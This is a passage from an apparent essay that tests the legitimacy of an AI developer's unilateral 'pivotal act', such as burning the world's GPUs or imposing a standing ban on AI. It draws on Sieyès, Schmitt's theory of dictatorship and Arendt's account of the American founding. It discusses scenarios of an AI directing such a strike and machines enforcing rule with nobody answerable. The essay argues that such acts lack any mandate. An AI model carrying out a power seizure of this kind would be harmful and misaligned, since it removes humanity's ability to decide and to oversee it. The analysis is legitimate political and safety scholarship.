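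A developer could honestly use one part of Sieyès's theory, the claim that anybody may call the nation together in an emergency. On that view, a laboratory that discovers a grave danger may raise the alarm, publish what it knows and press governments to meet. Like the king in 1789, it would be well placed to summon the nation but would have no right to decide for it. Critch's suggestion that laboratories demonstrate alarming capabilities to influential outsiders fits this model well.

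The developer would reply that there is no time to seek a mandate. Sieyès heard the same complaint about his proposed elections, and answered that the right procedure could have achieved more in four months than public opinion alone could in half a century. Four months would be tight if, as Yudkowsky guesses, the world will have between three months and two years, and Sieyès was planning for a single country that already had parishes to organize the voting. The lack of time may justify the developer in acting, but the developer would still be acting without a mandate.

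### Whether humanity can take the nation's place

A developer might claim to act for humanity, as the deputies claimed to act for France. Sieyès's account is more compatible with this claim than one might expect, because a nation in his sense exists before any law and needs no shared language or ancient institutions. But its members must wish to unite, and most people have shown no wish to form a single political body with everyone else.

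Survival might seem to make up for this, since nearly everyone wants to live. Sieyès distinguished the interest all citizens share from the interests of cliques and individuals, and he thought a common assembly should deal only with the shared interest. Avoiding extinction is about as pure a shared interest as there is, so it gives humanity something to decide together.

It does not give anyone a mandate, though, and Sieyès's own treatment of majorities explains why. In the July exposition he says that people who join a society unanimously want its benefits, and so unanimously want whatever means are necessary, but that the majority chooses among those means. People who all want to survive may still disagree about whether AI is likely to kill them, whether to prefer a treaty to sabotage, and how much damage they would accept to reduce the risk. A developer that burns the GPUs can point to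 the unanimous wish to survive, but it has made alone the choices that Sieyès leaves to the majority.

The head count does not help either. If 10,000 people build the most advanced AI and eight billion do not, the ratio is 800,000 to one, a far stronger majority than Sieyès had. But the eight billion have sent no deputies whose claims the ratio could support, and nobody knows how many of them would side with the 10,000.

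Scholars have begun to apply constituent power beyond the single state. Niesen (2020), in *Constituent Power*, notes that political actors and academics are returning to the idea in debates about transnational democracy. One unsettled question, he writes, is whether anyone can represent constituent power. Two contributions in Colón-Ríos and colleagues come closest to what a defender of pivotal acts would need.

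Eva Marlene Hausteiner writes about federal states, where the people exist in several layers, as citizens of a region and of the whole. She suggests that constituent power there is mixed and sets a more demanding standard of legitimacy, because decisions have to pass through these layers. She also identifies a "re-constituent" power in events such as secessions and annexations, which break the limits of a constitution without overthrowing it. A pivotal act might be similar, since it would leave every national constitution standing but move one important power elsewhere. But the comparison weakens the developer's position, because a mixed people would have to agree both as individuals and as members of their states.

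Voting by state and voting by head could easily produce conflicting results. In the United Nations General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with about 1.4 billion. Anyone who tried to consult humanity would have to choose between the two methods, and would face a dispute like the one in 1789 over whether the Estates-General should vote by order or by head.

Hjalte Lokdam argues that the European Central Bank could be seen as the product of a European constituent power, acting through extraordinary representatives of a many-layered people. That would give the bank democratic legitimacy, but also a rigid mandate. In a crisis like the one in 2011, officials might have to set the mandate aside to act quickly, and Lokdam worries that unelected experts would then be free of democratic control. An AI developer would be free of it from the start, since it would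 never have had a mandate.

Both cases begin with existing electorates, governments and treaties. Extending them to the whole human race is this report's own step, and it suggests that humanity could perhaps become a constituent subject through some layered process of consent. Humanity is not one yet, and a developer cannot make it one by acting on its behalf.

### Who acts when an AI carries out the deed

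In the standard example an AI would design the machines and perhaps direct them, so the developer may not be the one founding anything. Ricaud and Galushko studied a peaceful version of this problem, in which AI systems write constitutions, in *Can AI agents make law?* (2026). They ran 40 mock assemblies, each with a single language model playing all the members. The characters included an idealist, a pragmatist and a libertarian, and half the assemblies also had a would-be authoritarian called the Hegemon. The members debated, drafted and voted on a constitution for a community of AI agents.

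Many of the resulting 627 clauses resembled competent legal drafting, with bans on arbitrary termination and rights to due process, but the institutions behind these rights were often missing. Only 18 of the 86 clauses about ending an agent's existence specified who was allowed to do it. Only 13 assemblies mentioned humans in their constitutions, which the researchers attributed partly to how they had framed the task.

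Ricaud and Galushko call the exercise "a synthetic approximation of constituent power rather than a genuine legal founding" because the models have no sovereign political agency and no democratic mandate. The first reason may weaken with time, since the models they used were fairly modest and a stronger system might pursue a political plan of its own with great skill. But greater skill would not give an AI a democratic mandate, and even if it drafted a perfect constitution for humanity, it would be no more entitled to impose it than a brilliant law professor would be.

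Their results also show how much the people in charge can decide without noticing. The software loaded the characters alphabetically by file name, so the digital rights expert always spoke first. That character supplied 36% of the clauses whose origin the researchers could trace, against about 15% for each of the other regular debaters. The choice of model also mattered, with one model giving half its clauses to freedom of thought and expression and another giving that theme 12%. Ricaud and Galushko leave open who should set the task for such an assembly, and say that this question needs an answer before AI can make its own law.

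In a pivotal act, whether the AI is only an instrument depends on who decides what the ban covers. If the developer chooses the targets and the AI only finds and melts them, the AI is an instrument, as the soldiers were in 1799, and the developer is responsible for whatever order results. If the developer only tells the AI to keep the world safe, the AI has to decide which machines are dangerous, which countries to watch and when to stop. It would then be doing most of what Sieyès reserved for extraordinary representatives, and the developer who instructed it was not entitled to do that either.

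## The Weimar National Assembly of 1919: Schmitt's test for suspending or founding an order

The French deputies of 1789 openly set out to write a new constitution. A pivotal act is harder to classify, because its defenders usually describe it as an emergency step to get the world through the acute risk period. The German jurist Carl Schmitt distinguished emergency steps from foundings by asking who had given the person in charge their powers and what those powers were supposed to bring about. His main example was the assembly that met in Weimar in 1919.

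### Two kinds of dictatorship

During the First World War, Schmitt worked in Munich for the military office that administered martial law. He was still there in April 1919, when communists proclaimed a soviet republic in the city and troops crushed it. Soon afterwards he began *Dictatorship* (2014), first published in German in 1921. Its translators note that during the war he had already begun to distinguish laws from the "measures" that officials take in a crisis. A law is a general rule, such as a speed limit, while a measure deals with one situation, as when the police close a road because of a flood.

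In *Dictatorship*, a short article that shares its title with his book, Schmitt (1926) defined dictatorship as the exercise of state power, free of legal constraints, to overcome an abnormal situation such as a war. He distinguished two kinds, in which the dictator either works within an existing constitution or clears the way for a new one.

In a commissarial dictatorship, the constitution still stands, and the dictator is appointed under its rules to protect it. The model was the Roman republic, where a consul, usually at the Senate's request, named a dictator for at most six months. Kalyvas argues in *Dictatorship* that the concept is thoroughly republican, since republicans invented it. Schmitt's modern example was Article 48 of Germany's Weimar Constitution, which allowed the president to take whatever measures he thought necessary to restore public order, and to suspend seven listed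 basic rights. He had to inform parliament at once, and parliament could make him withdraw the measures. In the autumn of 1923, a military commander acting under this article banned the parliament of Saxony from meeting, and a government commissioner dismissed Saxon ministers.

In a sovereign dictatorship, the old constitution is no longer in force, and the dictator rules without legal limits until a new constitution takes effect. This usually happens after a revolution, and the dictator is usually an elected assembly.

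The two kinds of power can be hard to tell apart while events are still unfolding. Loughlin points out that in 1921 Schmitt himself could not say which kind Article 48 gave the president. By 1928 the republic looked settled, and he decided that the power was commissarial.

### The Weimar assembly and the French Convention

Germany's monarchy collapsed in November 1918. A council of people's delegates, supervised by workers' and soldiers' councils, governed for three months. It kept the old civil service at work and regarded itself as provisional. Voters then elected a National Assembly, which met on 6 February 1919. In *Constitutional Theory*, Schmitt (1928) describes this assembly as a sovereign dictator from its first meeting until the new constitution took effect on 14 August.

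For those 189 days no constitutional rule limited what the Assembly could do. On 10 February it passed a law setting up a provisional government, but a simple majority could have changed or ignored that law at any time. No other institution shared the Assembly's power, and it could take any measure it thought the situation required.

Schmitt denied that the Assembly was the sovereign, because it acted in the name of the German people, who had commissioned it and could dismiss it. It was like someone with an unlimited power of attorney, who may sign anything until the client revokes it. The unlimited power ended on 14 August. The same deputies went on meeting as an ordinary parliament, and when they set up a committee that month to investigate the causes of the war, it had only the powers the new constitution allowed.

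Schmitt's other main case was the French National Convention, which met in September 1792 after the fall of the monarchy. It decreed at once that any constitution needed the people's acceptance. It wrote one the next summer, and the voters approved it almost unanimously.

The Convention then put the constitution aside. On 10 October 1793, with France at war with most of its neighbours and facing revolts at home, it declared the government "revolutionary until the peace". The Jacobins, the radical party that dominated the Convention, ruled by emergency measures, including the mass executions of the Terror. The constitution never took effect, although the voters had accepted it, as the Convention's own decree required. In 1795 the Convention wrote a different constitution, which the voters also approved.

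### What can happen to a constitution

Schmitt also classified the things people can do to a constitution. He used "constitution" to mean a people's basic decision about its political life, such as the decision to be a republic. He called the articles of the written document "constitutional laws" and thought many of them could change while the basic decision stood.

| Change | What happens | Example |
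|---|---|---|
| Destruction | The constitution goes, and so does the authority that it rested on | The Russian revolutionaries of 1917 ended the tsar's right to make constitutions along with his government |
| Abolition | The constitution goes, but the same people or ruler keeps the power to make another | After Louis-Napoleon's coup of 1851, the French people were still the acknowledged source of the new constitution |
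| Amendment | Someone changes the text of particular articles | In 1919 the Eighteenth Amendment banned alcohol in the United States |
| Breach | The authorities depart from a rule in one case, and the rule stays valid | In 1922 the German parliament passed a special law extending the president's term to June 1925 |
| Suspension | The authorities set certain articles aside for a time, after which they apply again unchanged | Under Article 48, the president could suspend freedom of the press and of assembly |

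Some of these changes may be lawful or unlawful, depending on whether the authorities follow the prescribed procedure. The German parliament, for example, used the amendment procedure to extend the president's term. In December 1851, by contrast, President Louis-Napoleon of France dissolved parliament, which the constitution expressly forbade him to do.

Schmitt also thought the power to amend had limits. A parliament may use it to alter articles, but not to turn a republic into a monarchy, because the power comes from the constitution that such a change would destroy.

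### The three versions of the pivotal act

Schmitt's list describes what happens inside a single state. There is no world constitution, so applying the list to a pivotal act means going country by country.

One-off destruction comes closest to a breach. The actor would break the laws that protect property once, on an enormous scale, and those laws would remain valid. But the breaches on Schmitt's list are committed by people who already hold public authority, such as a president or a parliament. Leaving the law valid is not enough to make a crime a constitutional breach, since a burglar does the same. If a government ordered the strike, it might be committing a breach in its own country, but in other countries it would be carrying out an attack.

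In Schmitt's terms, an outsider who imposed a standing prohibition on building AI would be making law, because a ban that applies to everybody for decades is a general rule. The ban would resemble a suspension in that people would supposedly regain the freedom to build AI one day, as Yudkowsky's phrase "indefinitely pending an unlock" suggests. But in Schmitt's examples, the authorities suspend articles so that they can act more freely against a danger to the state, whereas here an outsider would restrict the authorities along with everyone else.

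The ban would not necessarily destroy the constitutions of the countries under it. The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to unite with Austria unless the Council of the League of Nations agreed, which temporarily left one clause of the Weimar Constitution without effect. Schmitt insisted that Germany was still a sovereign state. By the same reasoning, a country forbidden to build AI would still have its constitution, and its people could still decide almost everything else.

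The comparison is limited because Germany's government had signed the treaty, though under heavy pressure, and the treaty named a body that could give permission, whereas a country under a developer's ban would have signed nothing and might have nobody to ask. A standing prohibition is probably best described as founding a new authority above every national constitution on one subject while leaving those constitutions in place, a case that Schmitt's list does not include.

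Accelerated research could fall almost anywhere on the list. If the actor published a safe design and other countries' parliaments adopted it, they would be passing ordinary laws or, at most, amending their constitutions. Each raid on a foreign laboratory would be an isolated illegal act, like a small one-off strike. If the actor kept a permanent right to decide which laboratories to close, it would be running a standing prohibition with few targets.

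### Commission and return

To call any of these a suspension, a defender would need to show that somebody with authority under the existing order commissioned it and that there is an order to go back to.

A developer acting alone has no commission. Its government could give it one, but only for that government's territory. The emergency pact with Singapore that Yudkowsky once imagined would have made the act lawful in Singapore at most. The United Nations Security Council is the nearest thing to a worldwide authority. It can authorise force against a threat to peace, but any of its five permanent members can veto a proposal. A commissarial pivotal act is therefore conceivable, but if all five had agreed to stop dangerous AI, they would hardly need a developer to do it.

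In the Roman procedure, the Senate and the consul judged that there was an emergency, and normally someone else received the powers. This separation served as a check on the judgement. A developer would make the judgement and take the powers itself, so nobody would check whether its wish for the powers had influenced its judgement.

It is harder to say whether there is an order to return to. One-off destruction seems to leave one, because every law would apply the next day as it had the day before. When a flood recedes, the road is as safe as it used to be, but dangerous AI comes out of the ordinary order, in which anyone with enough money and chips may try to build it. If the actor lets that order resume, its rivals will rebuild and undo the work. Stopping them would take away a freedom they had under the old order, so that order would not have resumed.

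The old laws could come back into force if the world became safer in the meantime, as a vaccine allows a government to lift a quarantine. For example, researchers might learn to make safe AI so cheaply that nobody wanted the dangerous kind. A pivotal act might then count as a suspension in this one respect, though it would still lack a commission. That depends on the research succeeding and on somebody having the authority to announce that it has.

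### "Until the peace" and "until AI is safe"

Under both phrases, extraordinary power is supposed to end when a danger does. Peace is by far the easier condition to check, because the two sides sign a dated treaty and the public hears about it.

Even so, the condition did not work well in France. The Convention was running the war, so it had much influence over when peace would come. It dissolved itself in October 1795, while France was still fighting Britain and Austria. By then it had ruled that two-thirds of the new legislators must come from its own members.

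No treaty would mark the end of the danger from AI. Declaring AI safe would be a forecast, partly about systems that nobody has built yet. The people best able to make that forecast would probably work for the actor and rely on evidence from the actor's own AI. Announcing that the danger was over would also end their power. Even if they were honest, they might keep finding, year after year, another risk to rule out first.

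In his 1926 article, Schmitt described a revolutionary party that seizes the state by appealing to the true will of the people. The party promises to rule only until the people can express that will freely, but it decides for itself when that time has come. Schmitt counted this as sovereign dictatorship. A developer that claims to act for humanity until the danger passes resembles such a party much more than it resembles the Weimar assembly, whose members had at least won an election.

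Outsiders could see when the Weimar Assembly had finished its task, and its unlimited power ended when the constitution took effect. Such a developer could similarly set an end date for the emergency, or let an outside body declare it over. That body would need the power to switch off the machines, because its opinion alone would bind nobody. If the research took 30 years, as in the earlier illustration, the emergency would last nearly sixty times as long as the Assembly's dictatorship.

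### Whether deciding once makes a developer sovereign

In *Political Theology* (1922), Schmitt defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. His argument starts from the fact that laws are general rules written for normal conditions. No legislator can list every future danger or say what each will require. When something unforeseen threatens the state, somebody has to decide that the situation is exceptional and what to do about it, and no existing rule can settle either question. Schmitt thought this person had been the sovereign all along, though nobody may have noticed in quiet times.

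Schmitt illustrated the idea with a dispute in Prussia in 1862. The parliament refused to pass a budget, and the constitution had no provision for this. Bismarck's government claimed that the king could act wherever the constitution was silent, and it won the struggle. Most German experts on public law rejected Bismarck's theory but had no legal answer of their own, and concluded that "public law stops here." For Schmitt, the episode showed that the king could both discover a gap in the constitution and decide how to fill it.

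A developer that burned the world's GPUs would not fit Schmitt's account of the sovereign, even though it would also have declared an exception and acted on it. Schmitt's sovereign is responsible for keeping a state together. When Schmitt writes about breaches of the constitution, he attributes sovereignty to someone who is both able and authorised to commit them, and the developer would not be authorised.

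What happened afterwards would matter more, because on this reading sovereignty is the lasting ability to decide, and a single decision does not make anyone sovereign. If the police arrested the team the next morning and the government decided what to do about the missing chips, the government would still be making the final decisions. The team would have caused an emergency without governing anyone during it, as an assassin can. If the team's machines kept the police away and the team went on to decide which hospitals could have computers, the team would be sovereign.

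By Schmitt's account, an actor that withdraws but keeps its AI would look the way a sovereign normally does in peacetime. It would give no orders, but everybody would know that it could strike again whenever it judged the situation exceptional. To stop fitting that description, it would have to give up or disable the AI.

### Consent by acclamation

Schmitt thought that the people held constituent power in a modern democracy, but he expected an unorganised people to do little more than say yes or no to a basic question. They naturally do this by acclamation, the shout of an assembled crowd, which public opinion replaces in large modern states. He also accepted tacit consent, which people might show merely by voting in elections under a new constitution.

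If billions of people went on with their lives after a pivotal act, Schmitt's writings would give the developer only a weak argument that they had accepted the new arrangement. In *Constitutional Theory*, he says that silence in peaceful times signifies continuing consent. But *Carl Schmitt on the Transformations of the People in Modernity* (Herrero, 2023) quotes a 1927 text in which a crowd withholds its approval by keeping silent. Both can be true, because not complaining about an arrangement is different from staying silent when asked to approve it. After a pivotal act, somebody would have to decide which kind of silence this was, and the developer would be a poor judge.

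Schmitt also saw a problem with seeking people's consent afterwards. Napoleon and his nephew held several plebiscites on their new constitutions and titles, and voters overwhelmingly said yes each time. Government pressure explained part of this. Schmitt added that most voters wanted peace and order, and that a "no" would have meant disorder, so they gave belated consent to an accomplished fact. In a vote held after a pivotal act, a "no" could not restore the destroyed chips and might bring back the danger that the act had removed.

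Schmitt would not have accepted humanity as the people that holds constituent power, either. In his view, such a people must be conscious of being a political unit and want to act as one. He was also suspicious of anyone who claimed to speak for the human race. In *The Concept of the Political*, adapting a remark by the French anarchist Proudhon, he wrote that whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat.

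### Schmitt's Nazi allegiance

Schmitt joined the Nazi party in May 1933 and soon became a Prussian state councillor. In 1934 he published a defence of Hitler's murder of political opponents that summer, and in 1936 he organised a conference against Jewish influence on German law.

Emergency powers had helped bring the Nazis to that position. After the Reichstag fire in February 1933, President Hindenburg used Article 48 to suspend the seven basic rights "until further notice", and Germans did not get them back while the Nazis ruled. In March, parliament used the amendment procedure to let Hitler's cabinet make laws by itself. Schmitt had argued five years earlier that nobody could use that procedure to destroy the constitution, but he welcomed the new act as a provisional constitution.

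His conduct does not refute the distinction between commissarial and sovereign dictatorship. If anything, 1933 shows why the distinction is useful, because a power meant to protect a constitution helped to end it once nobody could make the president give that power up. "Until further notice" and "indefinitely pending an unlock" have the same defect, since both leave the end date to whoever holds the power.

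Schmitt also held, more dubiously, that the decision to make a constitution needs no justification from any ethical or legal norm. Someone who believes this can object to a founding only if it fails, however wicked it is. Herrero reports that John McCormick and William Scheuerman think this view commits Schmitt to dictatorship, but she reads him as a critic describing what politics had become since the French Revolution. Her reading fits his career less well than it fits his remarks on plebiscites.

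### The objection that constituent power justifies anything

Many people have used the idea of constituent power to defend governments that few democrats would support. Verdugo (2023) gives examples in *Is it time to abandon the theory of constituent power?*, including Pinochet's constitution in Chile, Hugo Chávez's rise in Venezuela and the authority of the Chinese Communist Party. Other scholars have called such cases abuses of the theory. Verdugo replies that they are compatible with its usual form, in which the people's power has no limits and a leader can claim to embody the people.

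Schmitt's version is even more permissive, because he allowed that an organised minority could hold constituent power without appealing to a majority. He saw elements of this in the councils that ruled Russia and in Italian fascism. On that view, even an AI company with a few hundred employees might hold constituent power if it won.

Democratic readers of Schmitt have tried to keep his idea of constituent power without its licence for dictatorship. In Herrero's account, Kalyvas separates extraordinary moments from normal politics, in which the people rule through representatives under a constitution and dictatorial moments are exceptions. This distinction is a good reply to anyone who wants to prolong an emergency. It is less useful when an order is being founded, because an elected assembly and a gang may both claim to act for the people.

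Joel Colón-Ríos, a constitutional theorist, adds the missing condition that constituent power belongs to everyone who will be subject to the new regime, which makes it incompatible with an imposed constitution. Andrew Arato and Gábor Halmai applied a similar standard to Hungary's 2011 constitution, which the governing party had pushed through parliament, and denied that it expressed the constituent power of Hungarian society.

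Verdugo thinks repairs of this kind face a dilemma. Most new constitutions follow a crisis, when parties and elections are working badly and no one can reliably consult the people. If institutions are working well enough to consult them, there is little need for such a radical power. The dilemma applies with some force to AI. A developer that has no time to ask anyone cannot show that the people support it, and governments that have time could make an agreement in the ordinary way.

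Doyle (2019), in *Populist constitutionalism and constituent power*, gives the account most favourable to a developer. He treats constituent power as a capacity anybody might exercise. He distinguishes "constituent might", the brute ability to create a working constitution, from the moral authority to create one. An autocrat's constitution can gain that authority later if it serves the people who live under it. Even an unjustified founding may gain it, because the new constitution may be the only one left that can coordinate people's lives.

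Doyle presumes against replacing an existing system that works reasonably well. A founder may replace it only if the new constitution would be so much better that the improvement outweighs the risk of ending up with no constitution. A developer could argue that existing governments work well in general but are failing on the one problem that might kill everybody. That argument is serious, but like Doyle's test it is about results. It could justify a ban on dangerous AI, and perhaps oblige people to obey the ban once it was the only one in force, without giving the developer any right to impose it.

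The democratic versions of the theory are stricter and exclude the developer, since the people who would live under its ban had no part in making it. Under Schmitt's version the developer would qualify, but so would anyone else who succeeded. If a rival stole the AI a week later and lifted the ban, it could make the same claim.

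## The American founding of 1776 to 1788: Arendt on promises, power and violence

Hannah Arendt, a German-born political theorist who fled the Nazis and settled in New York, thought that force could clear away an old order but could not establish a new one. Schmitt's theory, by contrast, can accept almost any founder who wins. Arendt's main evidence was the founding of the United States. It is also the most hopeful case for anyone who thinks an unauthorised founding can later become legitimate, because the men who wrote the US Constitution broke the rules they were working under and then asked for approval from people who could refuse.

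### The circle and two ways out of it

Arendt's *On Revolution* (1963) starts from a circular problem. The people who write a constitution cannot get their authority from it, since it does not exist yet, and the old constitution seldom authorises anyone to replace it. The founders are therefore acting unconstitutionally. They need power to act, and a reason why their laws should bind people who voted against them or were born later.

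The French revolutionaries answered both needs with the will of the nation, which Sieyès had placed above all law. Arendt thought they had simply put the nation in the place of an absolute king. A will can change from one month to the next, so she compared a constitution resting on it to a building on quicksand. Anyone who could plausibly claim to speak for the nation could also take over, as Napoleon did. *The European Constitution*, an essay that compares her theory with Schmitt's, reports that France has had seventeen constitutions since 1791. Schmitt regarded a single sovereign will as a source of stability. The number of constitutions supports Arendt's view over his, although defeat in war ended several of them.

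In Arendt's account, the Americans had power because they were already organised. By 1776 the colonists had run their own townships, counties and assemblies for generations. They lost their governors and royal charters in the break with Britain, but their assemblies went on meeting. Bodies like these sent the delegates who wrote the state constitutions, and the states then sent delegates to the federal convention of 1787. She argues that if the convention had tried to abolish the states, it would have destroyed the source of its authority.

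She traced these bodies back to promises. In 1620 the passengers of the *Mayflower* landed outside the territory where they had permission to settle, and agreed in writing to form a political body and obey its laws. Settlers in Connecticut drew up the Fundamental Orders in 1639. The king's charter of 1662 only confirmed what they had set up, and in 1776 Connecticut kept the charter almost unchanged but removed the king's authority.

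Arendt distinguished a mutual promise of this kind from consent to be ruled. Neighbours who agree to clear one another's driveways after snow make a mutual promise, and each gains the help of the rest. Someone who consents to be ruled is more like a tenant who accepts a landlord's terms and gets a flat, but no share in running the building. Political theorists had called both kinds of agreement a social contract, but she thought only mutual promises gave people any power.

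An older tradition, which included Machiavelli, held that founding was a job for one person. The seventeenth-century English writer James Harrington compared a commonwealth to a building, which needs a single architect. He added that no reasonable person would blame the founder for using extraordinary means if a well-ordered commonwealth resulted. This is very close to the case for a developer acting alone. Arendt objected that an architect has to cut and break his materials, and a founder's materials are people. She thought Robespierre had seen himself as such an architect, and that his violence had destroyed both him and the republic he was trying to build.

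### Why later generations obey

The colonists' promises could sustain them through a revolution, but later generations had not made those promises. The founders therefore looked for a higher source of authority, and the Declaration of Independence appeals to "nature's God" and to self-evident truths. Arendt disliked the appeal to self-evident truths because they leave nothing to discuss or vote on, just as people do not vote on whether two and two make four. But she noticed that Jefferson had written "We hold these truths to be self-evident", as if it mattered that people agreed to hold them.

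Arendt drew her own explanation of the Constitution's authority from Rome. The Latin word for authority, *auctoritas*, derives from a verb meaning to increase. Roman senators had authority because they were continuing the work of the city's founders, and Romans thought of later changes as additions to the foundation. Arendt saw the same process in the amendments to the US Constitution and in the Supreme Court's interpretations of it. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865 and the Nineteenth gave women the vote in 1920. Both changed the country profoundly, but the people who campaigned for them used the founders' procedure and so treated the Constitution as theirs to improve. On this account, much of the Constitution's authority comes from how Americans amended and interpreted it after 1788.

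Arendt also believed that the way people begin an enterprise sets the rule for those who join it later, and she quoted Harrington's remark that no commonwealth "born crooked" had ever become straight. This seems too strong. American officials drafted most of Japan's postwar constitution in about a week, while their army occupied the country, and the Japanese have lived under it without amendment since 1947. But they have had a parliament and free elections throughout, and could have amended it.

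If authority can grow in this way, a ban that began with a pivotal act might acquire some. For that to happen, people would need a procedure for narrowing, extending or lifting the ban, and enough control over the machines for their decisions to take effect. If the founder had locked the rules into the machines for good, later generations could not add to them.

### The ratification of 1787 to 1788

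The first American constitution, the Articles of Confederation, took effect in 1781. It declared the union perpetual and required Congress and all thirteen state legislatures to agree to any change to the Articles, so a single state could block any amendment. In 1782 Rhode Island rejected a 5% import duty that Congress wanted in order to pay its war debts, and New York later stopped a second attempt.

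In February 1787 Congress called a convention for the "sole and express purpose" of revising the Articles. Delegates from every state except Rhode Island met in Philadelphia that May. They worked in secret and resolved within a week to create a national government. Delaware had instructed its delegates to preserve each state's equal vote in Congress, but the convention gave the larger states more seats in the new House of Representatives. Two of New York's three delegates went home in July, complaining that the others had exceeded their instructions. On 17 September the remaining delegates finished an entirely new constitution.

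Article VII provided that the new constitution would take effect once specially elected conventions in nine states had ratified it. The Articles of Confederation had required all thirteen state legislatures to approve any change, so one refusal was enough to stop it. Stopping the new constitution would take five refusals, but it would bind only the states that ratified it.

Congress sent the text to the states without recommending it. Supporters and opponents argued about it in public for nine months before the ninth state ratified. New Hampshire's convention met in February 1788, adjourned without a decision, and approved the text in June. The vote was close in several states.

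| Convention | Vote | Delegates who would have had to change sides to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, February 1788 | 187 to 168 | 10 |
| Virginia, June 1788 | 89 to 79 | 6 |
| New York, July 1788 | 30 to 27 | 2 |

North Carolina's first convention declined to ratify the constitution, and Rhode Island's voters rejected it by about eleven to one in a referendum that many supporters boycotted. The new government began work in the spring of 1789 without either state. Opponents in other states won concessions. Massachusetts and several others recommended amendments when they ratified, and by the end of 1791 the country had adopted the ten now known as the Bill of Rights.

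Opponents of ratification did come under pressure. In Philadelphia a crowd dragged two members of the Pennsylvania assembly to their seats to make the quorum needed to call a ratifying convention. In May 1790 the US Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with Rhode Island, and eleven days later the state's convention ratified by 34 to 32. John Quincy Adams, in a phrase that Arendt quotes, said the Constitution had been "extorted from the grinding necessity of a reluctant nation". Even so, the two states that refused to ratify stayed out for more than a year, and nobody invaded them.

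### Madison's defence in *Federalist* 40

James Madison, who had done much to shape the new constitution, answered the charge of illegality in *Federalist* 40, a newspaper essay of January 1788. He noted that the convention's delegates had been instructed to create an adequate national government by revising the Articles. If revising the Articles could not produce such a government, he argued, the delegates had to choose between the goal and the method, and the goal was more important.

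Madison conceded that the convention had departed from its instructions by requiring only nine states to ratify the Constitution. He dismissed the point quickly, saying it would be absurd for a state with one-sixtieth of the people to decide the fate of the other twelve. In *Federalist* 43 he appealed to self-preservation, and suggested that the states had already broken the Articles so often that nobody was still bound by them.

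A developer could use the same arguments. If its government had told it to make AI safe by some limited method, it could say that the method was inadequate and the goal came first. If other governments refused to cooperate, it could ask why a few of them should decide whether everyone lives. But an agent that may ignore any limit that gets in the way of its goal has no limits, and an agent that found its instructions inadequate would normally consult whoever gave them before exceeding them.

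Madison's better argument was that the convention had only given advice. He wrote that its text would have no force unless the people approved it, and that their approval would "blot out antecedent errors and irregularities". Here the authorisation does work retroactively, because a vote in 1788 excused what the delegates had done in 1787. But it excused only an unauthorised proposal. If five states had voted no, the Articles would have stayed in force and the delegates' disobedience would have done Americans little harm.

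A pivotal act takes effect before anybody can vote on it, so a later vote would have to excuse destruction that had already happened. The Philadelphia delegates had no mandate to write a new constitution, but they submitted it for ratification instead of imposing it by force. A developer could follow their example by publishing a plan it had no mandate to write and waiting for governments to respond, provided it believed there was time.

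### Power and violence

Arendt (1969), in *On Violence*, complained that most political theorists treat violence as the strongest form of power, which makes it hard to distinguish a policeman from a gunman. She defined power as people's ability to act together, which belongs to a group and lasts only as long as the group stays together. Violence depends on implements, such as guns, that multiply their user's strength.

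A bank robber gets instant obedience but loses it once he leaves the bank. A government keeps people's obedience for decades because many people support it, including the soldiers who would have to fire on a crowd. When the soldiers stop obeying, the government's weapons are useless to it, and in the Hungarian revolution some of those weapons changed hands within hours. Power and violence usually occur together, but Arendt described the extreme of power as everybody acting against a single person and the extreme of violence as "One against All".

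Arendt used the same contrast to separate legitimacy from justification. Any legitimacy a group's power has comes from how its members first came together, so someone defending that power appeals to the past. Violence is a means, so someone defending it has to point to a future result. She concluded that violence may be justifiable but can never be legitimate.

This can look like a trick of definition, because most people would say that a police officer who forcibly stops a murder under a court's authority has used force legitimately. Arendt could reply that the state behind the officer is legitimate, but the blow must still be justified by what it prevents. On either description, a developer acting alone lacks the legitimate institution that the officer has behind him.

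### Whether a pivotal act is one against all

Arendt thought the extreme case of violence had never quite occurred. Even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs a secret police and informers. Slaves always outnumbered their masters, who could control them only by organising and supporting one another. The one development she named that could change this was robot soldiers, which might allow "one man with a push button" to destroy whomever he pleased.

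Machines that melt every GPU come close to what Arendt feared. They attack chips rather than people, but if they can also hold off the police, their owner no longer needs anyone's obedience.

The developer still falls short of the extreme case as long as it needs staff. If the operation takes 300 people, they have to agree among themselves, and any of them may resign or warn a newspaper. Critch worried that such a team would grow suspicious of its own members, which in Arendt's terms would mean it was losing power. As the AI takes over more of the work, fewer people have to agree. A secret strike by five people with obedient machines would be very close to the extreme case. A government that acted with the support of its parliament and army would be much further from it, at least in relation to its own citizens.

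The versions of the act also differ in the kind of rule that follows. Arendt defined "terror" as the government that results when violence has destroyed all power and then stays in control. A standing prohibition would not be terror in her sense, because parliaments, unions and clubs would still be free to act together on everything except AI. She called "rule by Nobody", in which no person is answerable for what happens, the most tyrannical kind of government. She meant bureaucracy, but the description also fits machines that go on destroying GPUs after their makers have left.

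Good results could justify the act, but they would not change Arendt's verdict on its legitimacy. She accepted violence in self-defence, where the danger is present and the purpose immediate, and she thought a justification became less plausible the further its goal lay in the future. On that view, a strike made a week before someone switches on a lethal system is much easier to defend than one made ten years earlier, and a thirty-year ban would have to be justified again as conditions changed.

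Arendt did not say how near the danger must be or how much harm an actor may do to avert it. The philosopher Richard Bernstein, in *Violence*, criticises her for never specifying when violence is justified. Someone deciding whether to burn the GPUs would therefore learn from Arendt what kind of argument to make, but not whether it succeeds.

The survivors might later meet, debate and set up an authority to control AI. That authority could be legitimate because they had agreed to it, but their agreement would not legitimize the developer. Similarly, if residents formed a council after a flood, the council's legitimacy would not extend to whoever opened the dam, even if he had good reasons.

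Arendt's claim that violence cannot create power offers less protection against a pivotal act than it seems to. In *Never Before Published Hannah Arendt on What Freedom and Revolution Really Mean*, she observes that military victory has rarely restored trust in a government or filled the gap left by the previous one. The rulers she had in mind needed that trust because they depended on clerks and soldiers. A developer that used machines to enforce its ban might never gain anyone's support and still keep the ban in place for as long as the machines worked.

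### Signing for a people that does not exist yet

In 1776 the delegates to the Continental Congress signed the Declaration of Independence in the name of "the good People of these Colonies". Two hundred years later, at the University of Virginia, the French philosopher Jacques Derrida asked what gave them the right to do so. Jefferson had drafted the text for the delegates, who claimed to act for the people. But Derrida said that the "signature invents the signer", since there was no independent American people to authorise the delegates until they had declared it independent.

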